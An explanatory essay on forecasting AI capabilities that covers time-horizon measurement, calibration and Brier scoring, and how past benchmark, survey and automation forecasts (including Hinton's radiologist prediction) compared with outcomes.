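# Weighing present limitations against expected improvement when forecasting AI capabilities

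## What the forecaster has to judge, and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating what AI systems will be able to do at a future date. A forecaster looking one to five years ahead usually starts with something a system fails at today and judges whether its successors will still fail at it. Governments, employers and AI developers cannot put off this judgement, because laws, training courses and data centres take years to prepare, while new systems appear every few months. The forecast depends on how much weight the forecaster gives to today's failure and how much to expected improvement.

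A forecaster can give present limitations too much weight by assuming they will last. Suppose a hospital tries a system on handwritten drug charts, finds that it misreads one chart in five, and plans to have its records office rely on human transcribers for the next five years. Eighteen months later, a new version misreads one chart in five hundred. The trial was sound, but the hospital was wrong to assume that its result would hold for later versions.

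The opposite error is to assume from an impressive result that a system can do almost the whole job. Suppose a law firm sees a system draft a faultless lease in three minutes and stops hiring junior lawyers. Two years later, the system still drafts good leases, but the partners have learned that drafting was a small part of the juniors' work. Someone still has to find out what the client promised in earlier deals and notice when the instructions make no sense. General caution doesn't prevent either error, because a forecaster who is wary of hype is more likely to repeat the hospital's mistake, and one who is wary of being surprised is more likely to repeat the law firm's.

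### Capability, automation and adoption

The law firm confused what a system can do with the work it can take over. AI forecasts have at least three targets, and people often mistake a forecast of one for a forecast of another. Capability is what a system can do under stated test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Automation means a machine does a task without a person doing it or fixing the result. Adoption means firms and people actually use a system.

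In software development, a capability forecast might be that by 2028 some system will solve 90% of a fixed set of programming problems that each take a professional eight hours. An automation forecast might be that a system will take a customer's complaint, find the fault in the product, fix it and deploy the fix, with nobody redoing any part of the work. An adoption forecast might be that half of all firms with developers will let systems work this way.

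The capability forecast can be right even if the automation forecast is wrong. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, gives several reasons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's test tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, whereas most jobs involve other people and standards of success that no program can check. The systems also performed substantially worse when METR's staff judged their output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In a January note on the limits of such tests, METR (2026) adds that some work is worth handing over only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time.

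Automation can arrive without adoption, because firms have to pay for it, reorganise around it and satisfy the law. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, cites the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Adoption can also come before automation. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, long before anyone could leave it to do a job unchecked.

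Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between a capability's existence, its deployment and its effects on society. They observe that a computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of labour at 2116. Some of the 69-year gap may reflect the wording of the questions, which is known to affect such answers a great deal, but quoting one date as the answer to the other question would still misstate the survey's results by decades.

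### How a time horizon is computed

A capability forecast needs a scale, and a single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems) rarely stays useful as one for long. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. A harder test then replaces the old one, but its scores are not on the same scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure that can be used across tests, called the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

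The calculation starts with human completion times. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from one second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean is. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

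Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. Success rates fall as tasks get longer. To describe the fall, the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0% and 100%. Its formula is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

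Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the length at which the system succeeds half the time), and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the probability of success is 80%, and it equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For an invented system with an h of two hours and a β of 1, the odds of success are simply h divided by t:

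| Task length in human time | Odds of success | Log-odds | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min 52 s | 64 to 1 | 4.16 | 98.5% |
| 7 min 30 s | 16 to 1 | 2.77 | 94% |
| 30 min | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | −1.39 | 20% |

Every fourfold cut in task length adds the same 1.39 to the log-odds, but the gain in percentage points shrinks from 30 to 14 to less than 5. Forecasters therefore extrapolate success rates in log-odds, which keeps the predicted rate below 100%. A straight line through the percentages would soon exceed that limit.

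In this example the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons for the systems they tested, which corresponds to a β between about 0.77 and 1. The top row of the table is the least reliable. METR estimated in its January note that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, almost none of them faulty.

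The last step is to plot each system's horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date. The slope of a straight line through the points gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months for 2019 to early 2025, and later measurements have shortened that estimate.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Systems usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be very different. According to METR's reference page, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It is therefore risky to interpret the decline in success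 on longer tasks as a steady chance of a fatal error per minute of work. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that results from a cross-section of tasks cannot separate the risk that builds up within a task from differences between tasks.

A horizon also depends on which people's times it is measured against. When Kwa and colleagues tried real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers, and the AI systems' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. A horizon thus compares a system with a capable newcomer. Horizons also differ between fields of work. METR's January note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, 44.4% of the tasks that are easy for people were hard for agents.

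Individual horizons are also imprecise. METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This is partly because the fitted curve has only one slope, so failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve and move the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) altered the results of the later Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

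Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not represent equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to the relation between how long tasks take humans and how difficult they are for AI. They found that difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, so a system gets from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

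METR had too few long tasks at the top of its scale, and marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, the models had to design tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

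OpenAI's internal figures show how much a model's measured time horizon can differ from the work agents complete inside a company. Its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had completed about half of METR's 12-hour tasks. The comparison is imprecise because the models and tasks differ, and OpenAI warns that its staff may give agents different work as they improve. Still, METR's own cautions would lead one to expect lower success on company work.

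### Probabilities, medians and intervals

A forecast that a system "may well" reach some target by 2028 can hardly be wrong, whatever the target. A probability can be checked, at least over many forecasts, if the question has a clear resolution rule, which says how to settle it once the facts are in. But Sarma and colleagues point out that to have such rules, forecasting platforms must replace "artificial general intelligence" with concrete criteria, which are narrower and usually easier to meet than the idea itself.

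Many questions ask for a date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a system will pass some test by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2029 and 90% by the end of 2035. The median is the end of 2029, since an earlier date is as likely as a later one. The period from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035 is an 80% interval, with a 10% chance on each side. Another forecaster may have the same median but give only a 1% chance by the end of 2027. The median alone would not show this difference to a planner who needs to act before 2028.

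A forecast interval also covers only the sources of uncertainty that the forecaster included. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and obtained an 80% interval about two years wide around mid-2029. They say the interval leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the test tasks resemble real work, and that these account for most of their uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to a working year, with bands that reflect variation among the chosen models but not uncertainty about the sample of tasks.

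### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 10% chance each, about one in ten of them should happen.

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, one who gave it 50% scores 0.25, and one who gave it 90% scores 0.01. If it does not happen, the forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01 and the one who said 50% again scores 0.25.

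If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 10% chance and one of them happens, the average score is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09. If three happen, the average is 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50% on every event. A forecast of 30% on every event would have averaged 0.21 in that case.

The score rewards honest forecasts. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

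Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose 50 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another says 90% for half of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% for the other half, of which 5 happen. This second forecaster is just as well calibrated but scores a better 0.09, because the forecasts also separate likely events from unlikely ones.

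All of this requires many resolved questions, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of them among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. The outcomes of AI questions also tend to be correlated. One unexpectedly strong model can settle ten benchmark questions in a week, so a forecaster who got all ten right may have made only one correct judgment.

### Inside view, outside view and reference class

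A forecaster taking an outside view chooses a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, and uses the frequency of the outcome among them as a first estimate. An inside view works from the details of the case itself. Suppose the best system solves 40% of a new benchmark, and the question is whether any system will pass 90% within two years. For an outside view, the forecaster lists earlier benchmarks on which the best score stood near 40% and finds the share on which a system passed 90% within two years. For an inside view, the forecaster reads the failed attempts and might find that most involve diagrams, a weakness developers are already working on.

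The quality of an outside-view forecast depends on its reference class. For a forecast that AI will do most of a bookkeeper's work by 2030, past benchmarks suggest a short wait, while the electrification of factories suggests a long one. These precedents cover different stages, since benchmarks show how soon AI might be able to do the work and electrification shows how long businesses might take to adopt it. Sarma and colleagues say that artificial general intelligence has no precedent, which limits how much any historical comparison can help. Their objection is much weaker for a narrow question, such as next year's best score on a particular test, because there are many past cases.

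## How past forecasts of AI capability turned out

The natural reference class for a new capability forecast is earlier capability forecasts whose outcomes are now known. If most of those were too low, a forecast made the same way today is probably too low as well. The size of the earlier errors suggests how far to adjust it.

In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks through the forecasting platform Hypermind. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of contest problems with free-form answers, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that, a year later, scores had risen to levels the forecasters had considered very unlikely. He and the experts he talked to had also expected slower progress.

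### The 2022 tournament

MATH and MMLU came up again in a much larger exercise. Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, convened 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. The others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that then occurred:

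| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters underestimated it more each time. If the olympiad is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.95 and the experts' is about 0.84, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

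The participants overestimated progress on climate technology, so they were not sceptical about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

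Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or slow-moving quantities whose trends persisted.

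That explanation fits AI benchmarks badly, because their scores move fast and a forecast of no change would have missed by even more than the participants did. But even the median of all participants' forecasts, which was much more accurate than the typical individual's, did not beat the trend rule. Forecasters therefore need a specific reason to depart from the trend, and the tournament results give little support to a general feeling that progress must slow.

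### The 2025 survey

A later survey drew on people who followed AI closely. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the coming year in AI, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which writes AI scenarios and forecasts.

The respondents were an unusual group, more likely than most to expect too much of AI within a year. AI Digest found them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, though most of these had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

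The bracketed starting scores in the table include o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open. The last column gives the error in log-odds, so that errors at different points on the scale are comparable. A plus sign means the forecast was too high.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |
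| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real Python software) | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | +0.55 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −1.03 |
| OSWorld (simple computer-use tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −0.57 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.03 |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Scores on Cybench and OSWorld rose much further than the median respondent expected. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but that was before it raised the recorded result from 66.3% to 72.6%. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, by about as much in log-odds as the OSWorld forecast was too low.

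Epoch AI found that respondents who commented on Cybench often mentioned how hard the tasks looked and did not extend the existing trend. Many also expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because success in a hacking contest suggests an ability to attack real systems. They misjudged what companies would publish, which lowered their forecasts of AI capability.

On SWE-bench Verified, respondents reasoned that coding tasks suited the new reasoning models, that developers were targeting this benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that scores fell short of the forecasts. It doubted at the time that faulty problems had held scores down. However, all the models it had run had together solved only 87% of the problems, so the median respondent expected a single system to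 solve more than all of those models combined.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but forecasts made before o3 appeared were about 30% too low, and the surprise of o3 pushed later ones to about 10% too high. An Epoch AI analyst also guessed too high in May 2025, expecting a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and later blamed this partly on reading too much into o3.

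About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the result, with an average of 81%, so these respondents judged their uncertainty about benchmark scores fairly well. They judged it less well for revenue, where only 58% of the intervals contained the outcome.

Revenue was the largest miss outside the benchmarks. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the starting value the organisers gave, $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct value for that December at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting value gives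 only $19.2 billion.

Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI agrees. But the rating could also rise if a model meaningfully helped people with only basic training create a threat in one of these categories. Respondents did not expect that either, though Epoch AI writes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have done it. The median respondent correctly expected higher ratings for cybersecurity and for models' ability to act autonomously.

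Public concern, by contrast, was lower than forecast. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Someone who expects AI to matter enormously may easily assume that the public will soon agree.

### Forecasts by the expert panel

The forecasters in AI Digest's survey looked one year ahead. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public with questions that extend to 2030 and beyond. Its early forecasts have quickly become outdated.

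In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected the best system to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. According to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, more than three years before the forecast date.

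The two scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Correcting a wrong answer key raises scores without any improvement in the systems, but it cannot explain the whole rise from 40% to 94%. Even if no system could have passed any of the faulty problems, a score of 40% on the old set would be only 69% on the sound problems.

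In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, would be 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

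However, a reader's comment under the institute's post points out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. The forecast of 14% equals about two problems, so the median expert's forecast was about three too low. Todd gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps because the benchmark's problem set changes over time. Both scores were far above the forecast for 2026, but a test this small cannot show precisely how far the systems exceeded expectations.

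The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed. That was above the public's median forecast and about nine-tenths of the other two.

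Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on at least one question. The median superforecaster predicted that an 80% horizon would reach eight hours in 2028, while the median expert predicted 2030. The difference between the groups in the 2022 tournament may therefore be a poor guide to which group will expect slower progress on a new question.

### A mathematics problem expected in 2054

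The widest gap between forecast and apparent outcome has been in mathematics. In December 2024, as part of a series of surveys, the research group AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 people who publish at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems, and people have solved only one. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

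In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If the solution is correct, it came about 28 years early. By October OpenAI was also claiming solutions to hundreds of other open problems.

Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the Navier–Stokes result, and Todd notes that this could take several years. The count of further solved problems also comes from OpenAI. A gap in the Navier–Stokes proof would remove the most dramatic case in the record, but it would not justify returning to the earlier view that mathematicians could ignore AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. These figures come from mathematicians' own papers, not from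 OpenAI. They measure adoption more directly than capability, and mathematicians may have become more willing to mention AI. Still, the claims of a substantial contribution would be hard to explain if the systems were of little use.

The delay in validation also affects how forecasts resolve. LEAP's experts gave a median probability of 60% that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The question also has an earlier deadline, at the end of 2027. Under the rule in Murphy and colleagues' paper, it resolves as "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute by the deadline, and otherwise as "no". If people solved the problem with AI's help, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI-assisted part is original and important and that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

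Todd gave a 7% chance for the 2027 deadline and now calls that forecast badly wrong. But if the proof is correct and validation takes until 2028, the question could resolve as no and give the forecast an excellent Brier score. Anyone using the question as evidence about AI capability will need to check whether the proof is correct as well as how the question officially resolved.

AI researchers expected faster progress on some tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in AI Impacts' previous survey, 2,778 researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new work, and download and fine-tune a language model on its own. The forecast period has not yet ended.

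### AI 2027 and Todd's comparison

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, forecast much more progress than most surveys did. It describes AI systems that speed up their own improvement by automating AI research. Todd cites its authors' later estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. At that rate, something the scenario placed twelve months after publication would happen after 13 to 17 months. Revenue, however, has grown faster than projected. The scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The scenario was meant to describe the most likely course of events, but its authors' median dates were later.

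In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts by several groups, and his own, with what had happened. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and he suggests that their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate as predictions for the next six to eighteen months. He found that forecasts of adoption and revenue were also too low. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

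Of the five forecasts he made with intervals, three results fell inside the interval and two were well above it. He explained that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last. He often placed his forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older one, but the faster trend continued. He had also treated gains in percentage points as equal steps. In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is an increase of about 0.7, nearly as much as a rise from 10% to 20%, while a rise from 10% to 12% is an increase of only 0.2. A forecaster who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects two more points next year is therefore unintentionally assuming a sharp slowdown.

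### Reasons to discount the record

Almost everything so far suggests that forecasters expect too little, but the record may exaggerate this for several reasons.

People who build benchmarks usually look for tasks that current systems fail, since a test that every system passes isn't informative. This selection alone can make later scores rise. Suppose a test-maker has 200 candidate problems. The best model always fails 100 of them and solves each of the other 100 half the time. The test-maker runs the model once and keeps the roughly 150 problems it fails, so its score on the new benchmark is zero. If the same model tries again, it will solve about 25 of them, or 17%, without having improved.

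Developers work directly on raising benchmark scores. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often lists SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to improve scores on it. The systems do get better at the tested tasks, but may not improve as much on similar work that nobody measures. Forecasters should therefore predict higher benchmark scores to account for this attention, but should not treat the whole rise as evidence of general ability.

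Tallying forecast errors before the forecasts' deadlines tends to inflate the share of underestimates, because the best score on a fixed benchmark can only rise. A score in 2026 can show that a forecast for 2030 was too low, but nobody can show that one was too high until 2030 is over. This bias affects Todd's comparison and the early LEAP results. AI Digest's survey avoids it because all its benchmark questions closed at the end of 2025. Its forecasts of benchmark scores were also the most accurate among these exercises.

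These forecasts also cover fewer independent cases than questions. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, and FrontierMath appears in AI Digest's survey, in LEAP and in Todd's comparison. Results on different tests are also correlated. If the four AI outcomes in the tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening. If the outcomes had been perfectly correlated, the combined probability would have been that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The superforecasters' mistake was probably much closer to a single 1-in-43 surprise than to four independent surprises.

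Finally, the people who score forecasts often have a stake in the answer. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, decided how the questions in AI Digest's survey resolved and chose the scoring method. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that he disclosed this and kept his own entry anonymous. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, has scored her own predictions for 2026 with a great deal of help from AI models, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Todd had argued publicly for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030 before he judged who had been too cautious. Opinions can affect an author's estimate that the world has moved at 70% to 90% of the speed of his own scenario much more than they can affect a benchmark score with a clear resolution rule.

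Scoring a different set of predictions can give the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what the site calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 the site had settled five of them, and only one, the olympiad gold medal, had come true. The four failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Sam Altman's about AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. Five predictions from an anonymous website are weak evidence, and several of the failures concerned jobs and workplaces, where capability is far from the only obstacle. Still, they show that a collection of bold claims by famous people will make forecasters look too optimistic.

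### How far forecasters run low

These objections explain away the low bias of some forecasters but not others. The bias is strongest among general forecasters and broad expert panels looking several years ahead. Participants in the 2022 tournament gave low probabilities to all four AI outcomes, and that result was not an interim count. The LEAP forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 is already too low and will remain so, because a best score cannot fall. Benchmark selection partly explains why scores rose so fast, but forecasters could have allowed for it, as many did on SWE-bench Verified.

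There is little evidence that people who follow AI closely are biased when they forecast benchmark scores a year ahead. Their errors on the four benchmarks in AI Digest's survey average −0.27 in log-odds, and correcting for that would raise a forecast of 50% to about 57%. But the errors range from −1.03 to +0.55, and four related benchmarks are too few to show that an average this small differs from zero. The AI Futures Project reports that some of its own staff did worst, relative to other forecasters, where they had expected too much. Jonas Vollmer, who came tenth overall, overpredicted SWE-bench Verified, and two of his colleagues overpredicted RE-Bench. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were also no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected them later. Accurately forecasting next year's scores is therefore little evidence that a person is right about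 when human-level machines will arrive.

How much to correct a forecast should depend on how it was made. Many of the low forecasts have causes that a forecaster can check for. Respondents to AI Digest's survey worked from an outdated revenue figure, and some used a starting score for SWE-bench Verified that o3 had already beaten. Murphy and colleagues told their panel that AI assisted with 2% of American work hours, a baseline that later research raised to about 4%. Other forecasters judged a benchmark by how hard its problems looked, or assumed that a recent acceleration would fade.

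Someone who has made one of these mistakes should redo the forecast from the latest score and the recent trend, which will usually raise it. After that, they should not raise it further just because other forecasters were too low. Forecasts can also be too high, as on SWE-bench Verified, where respondents who expected the usual rapid rise towards the top of the scale overestimated the score by about seven points.

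## How past forecasts of automation turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, but the best-known forecasts that AI would soon do people's jobs have overestimated how quickly this would happen. Raising every AI forecast to correct for the benchmark errors would therefore make the job forecasts worse. Several of the job forecasts went wrong in inferring from what AI could do that jobs would be automated.

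### Simon's forecast and other early predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) notes that no machine could do so by 1985. Simon and Allen Newell had written programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, and Simon expected similar methods to extend to everything else people do. But the methods only worked where a programmer could write down the rules and the goal, and nobody could write down the rules for recognising a face or crossing a cluttered workshop.

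Simon's forecast was about what machines would be able to do. In the same book he argued that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as work that requires dealing flexibly with rough surroundings. People who quote him as predicting the end of work by 1985 omit this argument.

Many people have predicted when machines will be as capable as humans. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 such predictions, most of them made since 1950. More than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. These findings are a good reason to distrust a confident date supported only by the forecaster's expertise.

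Armstrong and Sotala's review of past predictions is much weaker evidence about today's forecasts than about the ones it covered. They relied on statements they could find from people willing to name a date in public, and they had to turn vague remarks into single years. All 95 predictions also concern the same event, so they will eventually be checked against a single outcome, and in 2012 only those with the earliest dates could have been wrong already. Later surveys have better samples, but they have no outcomes to check either. Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers' median forecast for the full automation of labour was 2116, compared with 2164 in a survey about a year earlier.

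### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. According to AI Forecast Ledger (2026), the number of American radiologists rose 17.3% from 2014 to 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. The site also cites a 2025 projection that the supply will grow another 25.7% by 2055 and that the shortage of radiologists will persist.

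These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but they don't directly test his forecast that AI would read images better. Hospitals could hire more radiologists even if software outperformed all of them, for instance if cheaper readings led doctors to order more scans. Headcounts also respond slowly because an American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school. Many who joined the profession by 2023 had therefore chosen it before Hinton spoke or soon after.

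Radiologists have meanwhile adopted AI as a tool. In a 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, 48% of respondents said they used it, up from 20% in 2018. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most of these products look for a particular finding, such as a bleed in the brain. A radiologist also has to notice unexpected findings, compare the scan with the patient's history, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the report.

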